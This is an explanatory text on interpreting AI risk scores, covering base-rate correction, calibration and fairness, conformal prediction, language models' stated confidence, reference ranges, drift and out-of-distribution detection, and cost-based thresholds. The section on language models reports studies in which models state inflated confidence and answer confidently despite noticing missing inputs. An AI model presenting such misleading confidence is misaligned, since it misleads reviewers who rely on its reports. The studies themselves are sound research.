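The prior odds are the base rate expressed as odds, which are 1 to 9 at the hospital and 2 to 98, or 1 to 49, at the clinic. Dividing the clinic's odds by the hospital's gives 9/49. A score of 50% is odds of 1 to 1, and multiplying those by 9/49 gives odds of 9 to 49, or a probability of about 16%. The formula follows from the fraud flag's arithmetic. A calibrated score, expressed as odds, is the prior odds multiplied by a likelihood ratio, so if the likelihood ratio stays the same, only the prior odds need replacing.

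Adjusting a score for the clinic requires using the odds. Dividing by five because the condition is a fifth as common there turns a score of 50% into 10%, which is too low, and the error grows as the score rises. A score of 90% at the hospital corresponds to 62% at the clinic, but dividing by five would give 18%.

The correction assumes that scores are distributed as they were before, both among people with the condition and among people without it. This is most plausible when the base rate was changed deliberately by sampling. For example, a developer might train a fraud model on equal numbers of fraudulent and honest claims, drawn at random from each kind, so that the prior odds are 1 to 1. In an office where 1% of claims are fraudulent, a score of 90% from that model means about an 8% probability of fraud.

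The assumption often fails elsewhere. A unit that sees only claims a caseworker found suspicious has a high base rate, but the honest claims it sees are unusual. They probably share some of the features that raise the model's score, so a high score there is weaker evidence than the formula implies.

The correction can also be unnecessary. Suppose the clinic has a lower base rate only because its patients are younger, and the model already takes age into account. If patients of a given age with given symptoms are as likely to be ill as at the hospital, a 50% score still means 50%, and lowering it to 16% would badly understate the risk. The clinic can check this roughly by comparing its average score with the share of its patients who prove to have the condition. If the average is about 2%, the scores probably already account for the difference. An average well above 2% suggests that they need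 adjusting. With enough local outcomes, the clinic can replace the formula with its own reliability table, which requires no assumption about why the base rate changed.

### One score, two groups

A tool can be calibrated in each of two groups while its mistakes fall very unevenly on them. For example, a tool might give defendants either a 10% or a 60% risk of reoffending, with both figures accurate in both groups. Each group has 1,000 people, and a court treats 60% as high risk.

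| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 60% | 500 | 100 |
| Of these, reoffend / do not | 300 / 200 | 60 / 40 |
| Score of 10% | 500 | 900 |
| Of these, reoffend / do not | 50 / 450 | 90 / 810 |
| Base rate | 35% | 15% |
| False positive rate | 200 of 650, or 31% | 40 of 850, or 5% |
| False negative rate | 50 of 350, or 14% | 90 of 150, or 60% |

The false positive rate (1 minus the specificity) is the share of non-reoffenders who get the high-risk label. It is more than six times as high in group A as in group B. In group B, the tool misses most of the people who do reoffend. These differences arise even though nobody has tampered with the scores and, in both groups, 60% of people with a score of 60% reoffend.

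Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that conflicts of this kind are nearly unavoidable. They consider three conditions: calibration within each group, equal average scores in both groups for people who have the outcome, and equal average scores for people who do not. No scoring method can meet all three unless the groups have equal base rates or the predictions are perfect.

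A little algebra shows why. In a calibrated group the scores add up to the number of people with the outcome. Call the average score of those people y, the average score of everyone else x, and the group's prior odds o. Then

x = o × (1 − y)

That is 0.54 × (1 − 0.53), or 0.25, in group A and 0.18 × (1 − 0.30), or 0.12, in group B. Two groups with different odds can share the same x and y only when prediction is perfect, with y equal to 1 and x equal to 0.

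Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, reached a parallel result for labels such as "high risk":

false positive rate = prior odds × (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV × (1 − false negative rate)

The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who have the outcome. If two groups have the same PPV but different base rates, at least one of their error rates must also differ.

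The dispute behind both papers concerned COMPAS, a commercial tool that grades defendants' risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. The news organisation ProPublica had reported that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high risk. Defenders of the tool replied that its scores were calibrated. Chouldechova examined 6,150 defendants in Broward County and found that both sides had their facts right. A given score went with roughly the same reoffending rate in both groups, and the error rates were far apart. The base rates were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. (Calibration here means only that a score of 7 carries the same risk in either group. A 7 is not a probability of anything.)

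So a judge who mentally lowers group A's scores to make up for the group's high false positive rate would be misreading them. Whether a 60% risk justifies detention, given who will be harmed by mistakes, is a question about the court's policy.

A calibrated tool can still be unfair or careless. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018), a critique of statistical definitions of fairness, gives a hypothetical lending example in which black and white applicants within a zip code default at similar rates, but black applicants live in zip codes with relatively high default rates. A lender that scored people on zip code alone could be calibrated for both groups. It would also turn away reliable borrowers in poor areas who would have qualified on their own finances.

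### Intervals and prediction sets

Some tools show a range or a list of possibilities. A hospital's planning tool might predict that a patient will stay 3 to 9 days, with 90% coverage. This means the tool's ranges contain the actual length of stay for 90% of patients.

A range around a percentage, like the one in the violence assessment that Dawid quotes, by contrast expresses uncertainty about how often people in a group are violent. No single person's outcome can fall inside it.

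Conformal prediction is a popular way of producing intervals and lists with a stated coverage. For a diagnostic model that gives a probability to each of several conditions, it works like this:

1. Take some past patients whose diagnosis is known and whom the developer did not use for training, say 99.
2. For each one, calculate 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct diagnosis. The result is large when the model did badly.
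3. Sort the 99 results from smallest to largest and take the 90th. Suppose it is 0.85.
4. For a new patient, list every diagnosis for which 1 minus the probability is at most 0.85, which means every diagnosis with a probability of at least 15%.

If the model gives the new patient 55% for pneumonia, 30% for heart failure, 10% for a blood clot and 5% for something else, the prediction set is pneumonia and heart failure.

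If the new patient is like a random draw from the same population as the other 99, their result is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the order. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the first 90, in which case the set contains the correct diagnosis. This guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities aren't calibrated, though a worse model produces larger sets.

But the 90% is an average over all patients. Suppose that of every 1,000 patients, 900 have a common form of an illness and 100 have a rare form. If the sets contain the right diagnosis for 94% of the common cases and 54% of the rare ones, they contain it for 846 + 54 = 900 patients, which meets the 90% guarantee. A doctor who knows that a patient has the rare form would be wrong to rely on the 90% figure.

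A set with a single diagnosis also does not mean 90% certainty about that diagnosis. For example, a method that listed every possible diagnosis for nine patients in ten and none for the tenth would have 90% coverage. Every full list would include the correct diagnosis, no empty list would, and a reviewer would learn nothing about the illness from either.

A new setting also undermines the guarantee, which depends on new patients resembling the old ones. Developers can calculate separate cut-offs for groups they know about, which makes the coverage hold within each group if they have enough past cases. They can't do this for every individual, because each person has only one outcome.

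### Whether calibrated confidence improves decisions

*Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people decide better with calibrated AI confidence than without it. In the study, 184 people first solved each of 20 logic puzzles alone. They then saw an AI's suggested answer, with a statement that the system was highly, moderately or slightly confident, and could change their own answer.

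Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after they saw advice with calibrated confidence, but by only 2 points, barely distinguishable from no change, when the confidence was miscalibrated. They tended to accept wrong answers given with high confidence and reject right ones given with low confidence.

The contrast is striking, but it is probably larger than any real tool would produce. The AI was a script that gave the right answer to ten of the puzzles. Fregosi and colleagues called its confidence calibrated on a puzzle if it was high and the answer was right, or low and the answer was wrong. This was true of eight puzzles, and the reverse was true of seven. On the other five, confidence was moderate. By the usual definition, a single case can't be calibrated. A tool whose 80% is accurate is wrong in a fifth of the cases where it gives that score, whereas in the eight "calibrated"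 puzzles high confidence was always right. The experiment therefore compared confidence that was always a correct guide with confidence that was always misleading. Over the 15 puzzles with high or low confidence, it correctly indicated whether the answer was right in eight, about as many as expected by chance.

Other features of the design make the size of the gap hard to interpret. Everyone saw the same puzzles in the same order, so the two kinds may have differed in difficulty. The article also does not report how much of the advice for each kind was right, which matters because people who start out mostly wrong have far more room to improve when the advice is right.

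The experiment does show well that people follow an AI's stated confidence with little sense of whether it is reliable. Participants rated the AI's usefulness at 2.21 out of 4 when its confidence was calibrated and 2.09 when it was miscalibrated. Fregosi and colleagues take this as a sign that participants partly sensed the difference, but it is much smaller than the gap between ratings for high confidence (2.48) and low confidence (1.87).

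Studies with less extreme contrasts have been less encouraging. Nalisnick and colleagues cite one in which people did better when the AI's confidence was deliberately skewed, and another in which confidence scores helped equally whether or not they were calibrated. One explanation is that reviewers have information the model lacks. Suppose that claims with a score of 50% are fraudulent 80% of the time when the officer has doubts about the file, and 20% of the time when the officer has none. The score is calibrated overall, but it is too low when the officer is suspicious and too high when they are not, so it pulls them the wrong way in both situations. For its scores to be good advice, the tool would have to be calibrated separately for each situation.

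### Confidence stated by language models

A language model will give a percentage if someone asks how sure it is. Here too, reviewers can read the percentage as a probability only if the model's past percentages have matched how often it was right, and the evidence on that is mixed.

Michael and colleagues tested 11 models on five kinds of reasoning and knowledge questions and a forecasting task. On average, the models stated 88% confidence in their answers and were right 79% of the time. They were most overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, as people are.

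In the forecasting task, the models guessed the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and an age they had already reached, and stated the probability that the guess was within a certain number of years. Official life tables supplied the true probability. For a margin of one year, the models stated 34% on average, while the true probability was under 10%. For 20 years, they stated 80%, while the true probability was 92%. Confidence matched accuracy much more closely in reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, than in ordinary chat models. The reasoning models' average confidence was 53.5% and their average chance of being right was 54.2%, while the chat models' figures were 66.5% and 52.8%.

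Somewhat newer models vary just as widely. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 of them on 200 multiple-choice questions, some of which nobody could answer without having been in a particular place on a particular day. It used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so lower is better. Guessing among four options and always stating 25% gives an expected score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as the one human volunteer, but five models scored worse than 0.1875, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, then one of Google's most recent models. The Brier score rewards discrimination as well as calibration, so even 0.103 does not establish that answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. The leading models are now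 newer ones, which may do better, but each would need its own test.

It is also unclear what a stated percentage measures. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer questions and rate their confidence, then separately decide whether to give a user the answer or say "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted that decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right. In four models that did not reason first, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.51 to 0.68 for telling right answers from wrong ones. The probability the model internally assigned to the chosen option did better, at 0.62 to 0.80, but many commercial systems do not reveal it.

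A model's confidence score also depends on how one asks for it. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) found that equivalent wordings of the confidence question can change the score enough to alter a threshold-based decision, even when the answer stays the same. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026), a model wrongly expressed certainty in 80% of uncertain cases when it had to give a number, and in 14% when it could use words.

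Even a model that could report its overall error rate exactly might be unable to identify which of its answers were wrong. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) puts the AUROC of confidence signals at 0.70 to 0.85 for realistic factual questions. It estimates that cutting an error rate from 25% to 5% by withholding doubtful answers would also discard more than half of the correct ones.

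A benefits officer who reads "confidence: 90%" under a generated assessment therefore has an untested score. To read it as a probability, the office would need a reliability table for that model, made with the same wording of the question and on files like its own rather than on trivia questions. If the office sends only difficult files to human reviewers, the pattern that Michael and colleagues found suggests that reviewers will see the most inflated confidence scores.

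### How readers take a model's confidence

Most generated text comes with no percentage, so readers judge its reliability from the prose, and they do it poorly. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people answers with explanations from three older models and asked how likely each answer was to be right. The readers generally overestimated the models. The readers' AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones was about 0.6, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' internal probabilities. Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at spotting errors.

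When the wording matched the model's internal confidence (for instance, "I am not sure" where the probability was low), readers' estimates improved in both calibration and discrimination. Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, because they could see that an answer was doubtful but did not know enough to choose a better one. Specialists might know enough to do so.

Wording is riskier when nobody has matched it to the evidence. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) found that when GPT-4o used phrases expressing near-total certainty, 15% of its answers were wrong, with rates of 11% in English and 18% in Mandarin. They also report that people tend to rely on plain statements, which express neither confidence nor doubt, even more than on emphatic ones.

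The confidence an AI displays can also affect reviewers' confidence in their own decisions. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' confidence was only about a quarter of a point higher on a seven-point scale when the AI's certainty was high.

Adding uncertainty figures to a model's answer does not reliably help people judge it. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with answers from a language model, half of them wrong. Participants saw either no measure of uncertainty or one for the whole answer, for each step of the reasoning or for each word. Accuracy was 66% without a measure and between 62% and 65% with one, differences small enough to be due to chance. Because the model's uncertainty figures were not calibrated, the experiment can't show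 whether calibrated ones would have helped.

Showing uncertainty word by word raised participants' agreement with the model from 67% to 73%. Participants who saw uncertainty for each step of the reasoning became less sure of their own answers, yet they opened the links supplied with the model's answer in 32% of cases, compared with 56% for participants who saw no uncertainty. They also ran fewer web searches. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the step-by-step display let participants judge the answer's reliability without leaving the page.

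## Normal ranges and unusual scores

Reviewers can make sense of many AI scores only by comparing them with the scores of other cases, because the scores are not calibrated probabilities. Medical laboratories have long worked this way. Timbrell (2024), in *The Role and Limitations of the Reference Interval Within Clinical Chemistry*, imagines two blood tests that both come back at 51. That result is very high for C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation, but could be normal for ferritin, which reflects the body's iron stores. Doctors can tell the difference because the laboratory supplies a reference interval with each result.

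A normal range is usually the central 95% of results from healthy people. To set one, a laboratory recruits people who meet stated criteria for health, measures them all and cuts off the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% of results. Guidelines recommend at least 120 people, which leaves 114 inside the range and three beyond each end. Because so few people determine each limit, the limits are uncertain.

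A deployer can set a normal range for an AI score by choosing a reference population, scoring everyone in it and taking the middle 95% of the scores. The range shows only whether a score is unusual for that group, though most people take "normal" to mean more than that.

### Common, healthy, safe and below the threshold

According to Timbrell, "normal" can suggest healthy, common, harmless or desirable, and patients who hear that they are outside the normal range may worry needlessly. Reviewers of AI scores have four ideas to keep apart:

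| A score is | if |
|---|---|
| common | many cases in the reference population have similar scores |
| healthy | the case does not have the condition the tool looks for |
| safe | leaving the case alone is unlikely to lead to serious harm |
| below the action threshold | the organisation's rule does not call for a different action |

A reviewer can look up whether a score is common or below the threshold, but has to infer whether the person is healthy or safe.

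A test result can be typical of apparently healthy adults and still be high enough to act on. In the *Nationwide Multicenter Reference Interval Study for 28 Common Biochemical Analytes in China*, the upper reference limits for total cholesterol, LDL cholesterol, triglycerides and uric acid were all higher than the clinical decision limits, the levels at which experts advise prevention or diagnosis. A normal result also doesn't rule out disease. *Reference ranges for clinical electrophysiology of vision* points out that a patient may have a disease that does not affect the measurement.

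Thresholds can also change while people's health stays the same. In 1997 the American Diabetes Association lowered the fasting glucose threshold for diagnosing diabetes from 7.8 to 7.0 mmol/L (Gounden and Moodley, *What's in a number*, 2025). Someone at 7.4 was then above the threshold without any change in their blood. A result below the threshold doesn't guarantee safety either, because no achievable glucose level rules out future damage to small blood vessels.

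### One in twenty

By construction, a 95% range excludes one in twenty of the healthy people it describes. A reviewer who sees many indicators at once will therefore find something abnormal in most healthy people. If there are n independent indicators, the chance that a healthy person has at least one abnormal value is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

If each normal range covers 95% of healthy people and the indicators are independent, a healthy person's chance of at least one abnormal value is 5% with one indicator, 40% with ten and 64% with twenty. With twenty, a healthy person has one abnormal value on average, and 26% of healthy people have two or more. Likewise, an honest claim would have about one of twenty fraud indicators marked in red on average, if their ranges were set the same way.

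Indicators in a real file are seldom independent. If all twenty rose and fell together, only 5% of healthy people would have an abnormal value, compared with 64% if the indicators were independent. For related indicators, the share usually lies between the two. It is also lower if only high values matter, because each range excludes just 2.5% of healthy people at the top. With twenty independent indicators, 40% of healthy people would then have at least one high value.

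Wider ranges would produce fewer false alarms. Timbrell cites a proposal to use the central 99.9%, which would cut the chance of an abnormal result in ten tests from 40% to 1%. But more ill people's results would fall inside the range, and a laboratory could not estimate such extreme limits from 120 volunteers.

### High percentiles and low probabilities

A score at the 99th percentile sounds alarming, but the base rate limits how alarming it can be:

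share of the top 1% with the outcome ≤ base rate ÷ 1%

Suppose 1 case in 1,000 has the outcome. Among 100,000 cases, 100 have the outcome, and the top 1% of scores covers 1,000 cases. Even if a tool ranked every case perfectly, only 10% of the cases in its top 1% would have the outcome, and with a real tool the share would be lower.

Breast screening shows the same effect. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested two versions of Transpara, a commercial tool that scores mammograms from 1 to 10, on 117,709 past examinations from Norway's screening programme. The newer version gave 12,605 of them the top score. Doctors found cancer in 778 of these (6%), either at the screening or within about two years. That is almost eight times the average of 0.8%, but the other 94% had no cancer diagnosis in that time.

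Conversely, a score that is ordinary for a group may still call for action. In *Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions*, Codlin, Vo and colleagues (2025) tested software that looks for signs of tuberculosis on chest X-rays from 2,708 people in a screening programme in Ho Chi Minh City. The newer version gave a median score of 0.61, above the default cut-off of 0.50, so at least half of the group qualified for a laboratory test. The high median is unsurprising, since most of these people were included because a radiologist had already seen something suspicious, and 10.3% of the group had tuberculosis.

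### What moves a score besides the case

To compare a score with a normal range, a reviewer needs to know who is in the reference population and how their scores are distributed. Even two groups of similar patients can have very different score distributions. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) applied one commercial AI tool to 22,673 mammograms from a Swiss screening programme that used three makes of machine. The tool gives scores from 0 to 100.

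| | Siemens | GE | Philips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median score, all mammograms | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| Median score, cancers found at screening | 75 | 74 | 28 |
| Cancers missed with one cut-off of 23 for all machines | 2 of 62 | 2 of 20 | 12 of 33 |
| Cancers missed with a separate cut-off for each machine | 4 of 62 | 2 of 20 | 8 of 33 |

A score of 28 is typical of a cancer on the Philips machine but well below most cancers' scores on the Siemens machine. A radiologist who reads images from both without knowing this would find the Philips scores too reassuring. At first, neither the programme nor its radiologists knew about the difference.

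Separate cut-offs reduced the share of mammograms flagged from 18.6% to 12.7%, but the tool still missed almost a quarter of the cancers on the Philips images. Blum and colleagues suspect that its training data included too few Philips images. The study included few cancers, and the cut-offs probably look better than they would in use because the researchers chose and tested them on the same cases.

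Reviewers also need to know how much a score varies when nothing about the case has changed. Laboratories estimate this from the imprecision of the test and the natural fluctuation within a person, and can calculate a "reference change value" that a real change should exceed. Suppose repeat scans of each unchanged patient give scores with a standard deviation of 3 points. The difference between two scans then has a standard deviation of 3 × √2, or 4.2, and 95% of unchanged patients will show a difference of less than 1.96 × 4.2, or about 8 points. A rise from 40 to 46 is therefore weak evidence that a patient is getting worse. Gounden and Moodley think most clinicians don't know they can ask laboratories for a result's uncertainty.

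Repeating an AI score can mean running the same file again or taking a new image. Many models give identical scores for identical files, though language models may not. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) reports that one language model changed 0.7% of its answers when it was sent the same questions twice. Rerunning identical files does not show how much the score would change if the patient stood slightly differently for a second X-ray. When reviewers rescore only their most extreme cases, those scores also tend to move back toward the average, because some were extreme by chance.

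Software updates can shift the whole scale. In Codlin and colleagues' test, the median score rose from 0.35 with the old version to 0.61 with the new one for the same X-rays. A patient whose score rose that much between two visits might not have changed. With the old version, a cut-off of 0.217 caught 90% of tuberculosis cases with a specificity of 45.8%. With the new version, the same cut-off caught 96%, but specificity fell to 23.1%. The new version flagged 570 more people for testing at that cut-off, of whom 17 had tuberculosis. Raising the cut-off to 0.480 restored roughly the old performance.

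Individual scores can also change between software versions even when the overall share of high scores stays about the same. The two Transpara versions gave the top score to similar shares of examinations, 10.1% and 10.7%. But with the newer version, 58 of the 737 cancers found at screening rose to the top score, including a four-millimetre tumour that went from 5 to 10, and 11 dropped below it. Among cancers diagnosed between screenings, 23 rose to the top score and 24 dropped below it.

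*Beyond overall accuracy*, a review of AI in tuberculosis screening, recommends treating an update as a change to a clinical intervention. This means trying the new version alongside the old one, setting a new cut-off and keeping a way to return to the old version. *A guide for the deployment, validation, and accreditation of clinical digital pathology* suggests processing the same slides on the old and new systems and comparing the results. Reviewers benefit only if someone tells them what changed, and the simplest way is to show the version number beside every score, including past ones.

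### Ordinary scores on unusual inputs

All these comparisons are valid only if the case is the kind the tool was trained on. If it isn't, the score may look ordinary but be meaningless. In eye clinics, for example, photographs of the outside of the eye and even chest X-rays can accidentally end up in a system meant for retinal images, according to *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026).

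Lotfinia and colleagues asked AI models whether chest X-rays showed particular findings, then replaced every X-ray with the same photograph of a cat. One model, Gemma-4-26B, usually refused, most often with "I cannot answer this question because there is no chest". When it did answer, it answered "no", as did two other models that normally use the image. On a screen, that "no" looks the same as a healthy patient's result. A simpler image classifier answered "yes" to 84% of the questions. Gemma refused far less often when the image was random noise, in fewer than half of cases.

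A classifier can give a high confidence score to an input unlike its training data because it has to divide its confidence among the labels it knows. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a model trained to tell cats from dogs may confidently label an aeroplane as one or the other if the aeroplane has a feature that separates the two.

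Missing information can be just as hard to see. Many models need a value in every field, so developers fill the gaps, often with the average. A half-empty file then resembles an average case and tends to get an unremarkable score. A missing-data flag, which lists the blank fields, is a simple remedy and is reliable when the fields really are blank, but it won't catch an unknown income that someone entered as 0.

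Models that write text sometimes report that an input is missing and answer anyway. In *Conviction Without Evidence* (2026), a model was given 60 medical exam questions with a blank placeholder in place of each image. It mentioned the blank image in 35 responses but declined to answer only four to six questions. In *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* (2026), replacing images with written descriptions cut a model's accuracy from 88% to 72% and left it severely overconfident.

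### How well the warnings work

Out-of-distribution detectors try to recognise inputs that differ from the training data. A warning from one means that the tool's past performance may not indicate how reliable it is in this case. The warning is not evidence that the patient is ill or that the score is wrong.

Li and colleagues argue that the usual detectors of unfamiliar inputs measure something other than unfamiliarity. Some measure how uncertain the model's choice of label is, but that uncertainty can be high for a typical borderline case and low for an image of something absent from the training data. Others measure how far the model's internal representation of an input is from those of its training examples, which fails when the model never learned the features that would distinguish the unfamiliar input. In one demonstration, a model trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks represented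 dogs much as it did cats, and a standard distance-based detector distinguished dogs from familiar images with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

Detectors can do very well on easy tests. *A Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Framework for Brain Tumor MRI Classification* (2026) reports 99% accuracy for a filter that separates brain MRI scans from other images. The test used 50 MRI scans and 50 other images, such as photographs and X-rays. It included no brain CT scans or damaged MRI scans, which would be harder to spot. Even a filter that made no mistakes on 50 images could still have a true error rate of nearly 6%.

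Subtle problems are harder to detect. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026), Anthony, Liang and colleagues tested 40 detection methods, mostly on pictures of skin lesions that contained ink marks or colour charts absent from the training images. Most methods were better at detecting marks that were similar in colour to the lesion. For one widely used method, the AUROC was 31.5% higher for red ink than for black. Recolouring the charts had a similar effect, so the colour itself mattered. The marks that detectors tended to miss still affected the lesion classifier, whose accuracy fell by 9 percentage points on images with black ink and by 20 on images with purple ink.

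An AUROC does not show how many false alarms a reviewer will face, so researchers often report the false alarm rate at the setting that catches 95% of unusual inputs. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) explains this measure. Many of the detectors in *OpenMIBOOD* (2025) had high false alarm rates at this setting on medical images.

As with the fraud flag, most warnings are false alarms if unsuitable inputs are rare. If 1% of scans are unsuitable, and a detector catches 95% of them but wrongly flags 10% of the rest, only 9% of its warnings are correct. Adjusting the detector to miss fewer unsuitable scans lowers that share further. *Toxicity Assessment in Preclinical Histopathology via Class-Aware Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) found that pushing the miss rate closer to zero led to too many false alarms on whole tissue slides. Checking many patches on each slide probably contributes. If software checks 1,000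 patches per slide and wrongly flags one patch in 1,000 on average, 63% of normal slides will have at least one flag.

### Watching for drift

Drift monitoring means looking for changes across many cases, such as a gradual rise in scores after a hospital buys new scanners. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, describe a trial of Google's mammography system at 12 London sites, where its results did not affect patients' care. They had set its cut-off using images from 2016. In 2023 it flagged 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human reader flagged 3.8% and 5.3%. The system still ranked cases as well as before, but the old cut-off no longer suited the scores.

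The team noticed within about two weeks because the share of women flagged is visible immediately. A loss of accuracy would have been much harder to see. The trial found 73 cancers in about six weeks, or about 12 a week, and weekly results varied a great deal, so chance could easily hide a few extra misses.

Whether a monitor reports drift also depends on its alarm rule. *Clinical Validation and Post-Implementation Performance Monitoring of a Neural Network-Assisted Approach* describes a laboratory that uses AI to look for remaining leukaemia cells. Over six months, 26 of 874 samples triggered alerts, which the laboratory attributed to individual oddities. It would declare drift only if at least five samples from the same day deviated in the same direction. With roughly seven samples per working day, this rule would catch a sudden fault affecting most samples but could easily miss a slow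 change affecting one in ten.

Scores may still be sound when a monitor detects a change in the inputs. *Agentic systems in computational pathology*, a review, notes that a large shift can be harmless, and that a mistaken base-rate correction, like the one that would mislead the clinic with younger patients, can make calibration worse. It also summarises *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, a study of 143,049 patients at seven hospitals by Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in which a monitor found harmful changes without data on patients' outcomes. During the COVID-19 pandemic, a model that the researchers updated whenever the monitor raised an alarm outperformed one they did not update. Each update can shift the scale again, so the deployer has to measure the normal range again before reviewers compare new scores with old ones.

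## Action thresholds

A normal range can show that a score is unusual, but not what to do about it. Organisations therefore set an action threshold, the score at which a rule calls for a different action. The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be, which the scores don't show.

### The cost rule

Suppose a case has a probability p of having the outcome, and a reviewer can either act on it or leave it alone. Acting on a case without the outcome is a false alarm and costs C_FP. Leaving a case with the outcome alone is a miss and costs C_FN. The expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × C_FP, and the expected cost of leaving the case alone is p × C_FN. Acting is cheaper when the second is larger, which rearranges to

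p > C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN)

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for acting is 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 10%. Among cases just above 10%, about nine actions in ten are unnecessary, but acting is still right because the one miss it prevents would be as bad as the nine false alarms combined.

The threshold depends only on how the harm of missing a case compares with the harm of acting needlessly, and that ratio changes with the action. In the benefits office, a claimant flagged by the fraud tool has a 15% chance of having committed fraud. If missing a fraud is nine times as bad as making a needless phone call, the threshold for phoning is 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 10%, so officers should phone all 585 flagged claimants, though 495 of them are honest. Suspending an honest family's payments does far more harm than a phone call. If a needless suspension is half as bad as missing a fraud, the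 threshold for suspension is 1 ÷ (1 + 2), or 33%, so the flag alone doesn't justify it.

The same problem has higher stakes in medicine. *Development and external validation of an interpretable machine learning model* describes a tool that predicts in-hospital death among neurocritical care patients. In an external test, nearly 70% of the patients it classified as high risk survived to discharge. A 30% risk of death could easily justify closer monitoring, but the study warns against using the threshold to limit treatment or withdraw life support.

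Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019), in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, apply the rule to ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model. They measure harm as the percentage of women who die or suffer severe illness. They estimate this at 95% for a missed cancer and 15% for a cancer that doctors catch, because some women do badly even with early treatment. The harm of missing a cancer is therefore the difference, 80 percentage points. The harm of an unnecessary operation on a benign tumour is 5%, from complications such as blood clots. The threshold is 5 ÷ (5 + 80), or about 6%.

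That seems very low for surgery, and it produces many more mistakes than a higher threshold would. The sensitivity and specificity that Wynants and colleagues report at each threshold make it possible to estimate the consequences for 1,000 women, of whom 410 have cancer, as in their data:

| Threshold | Cancers missed | Unnecessary operations | All mistakes | Deaths or severe illness due to the mistakes |
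|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 8 | 230 | 238 | 18 |
| 31% | 49 | 89 | 138 | 44 |
| 50% | 98 | 59 | 157 | 82 |

The 31% threshold produces the fewest mistakes but harms more than twice as many women as the 6% threshold. A statistician asked for the "most accurate" cut-off would still choose 31%, because a missed cancer and an unnecessary operation each count as one mistake.

The rule requires a calibrated probability. An office whose scores are not calibrated can still apply it by finding the score at which 10% of past cases had the outcome. The rule also requires somebody to put numbers on harms that are hard to compare, and the 6% is only as reliable as the guesses of 95, 15 and 5. Asking how many false alarms would be acceptable for each true case can make the judgement easier. A threshold of 6% means accepting 16 operations on benign tumours for each cancer. Wynants and colleagues suggest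 that a more risk-averse person might go down to 1%, which means accepting 99 such operations. For cheap tests, people accept more false alarms. *Utility of pre‐operative haemoglobin concentration to guide peri‐operative blood tests* considers thresholds between 0.1% and 1% for blood tests around hip and knee replacements. At 0.1%, a clinician accepts up to 999 unnecessary tests to find one patient who needs a transfusion.

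### Thresholds that come from data or capacity

Many thresholds have no such reasoning behind them. Developers often choose the one that maximises some statistic on their test data, such as Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. This choice contains a value judgement too, although it looks neutral. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* (Bernstein, Chung and colleagues, 2026) tested the breast cancer model Mirai on 114,229 past mammograms, 864 of them from women diagnosed with cancer within a year. Youden's J gave a threshold of 0.20, which the paper calls mathematically optimal. The statistic gives equal weight to the share of cancers found and the share of healthy women cleared. One cancer therefore counts as much as 131 healthy women, but only because the data contain 131 healthy women for each cancer. In a clinic where cancer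 was twice as common, a cancer would count for about half as much.

A statistically chosen cut-off may not mark any change in the patients. *Do Optimal Prognostic Thresholds in Continuous Physiological Variables Really Exist?* reviews published cut-offs for measures such as peak oxygen consumption and concludes that they often just mark the middle of the group studied. Doctors who adopt such a cut-off may be treating patients according to whether they would have been above or below average in the original study.

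Other thresholds depend on how many cases staff can review. If a benefits office has enough investigators for 200 files a month, it can open the 200 with the highest scores. The threshold is then the 200th file's score, which might mean a 12% chance of fraud in one month and 4% in the next. A claimant just above the threshold may be there only because fewer files had high scores that month, and scoring below it does not clear anyone of fraud.

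Managers can check the office's capacity against the cost rule. Suppose the rule is to open every file with more than a 10% chance of fraud. If the 201st file has a 12% chance, the office is leaving files closed that it has reason to open, and managers can decide whether to hire. If the 200th file has a 4% chance, investigators are wasting time and bothering honest people to fill a quota. Scarcity also affects the threshold itself. Wynants and colleagues point out that where waiting lists are long, a false alarm does more harm because it delays treatment for someone who needs it, so the threshold should rise.

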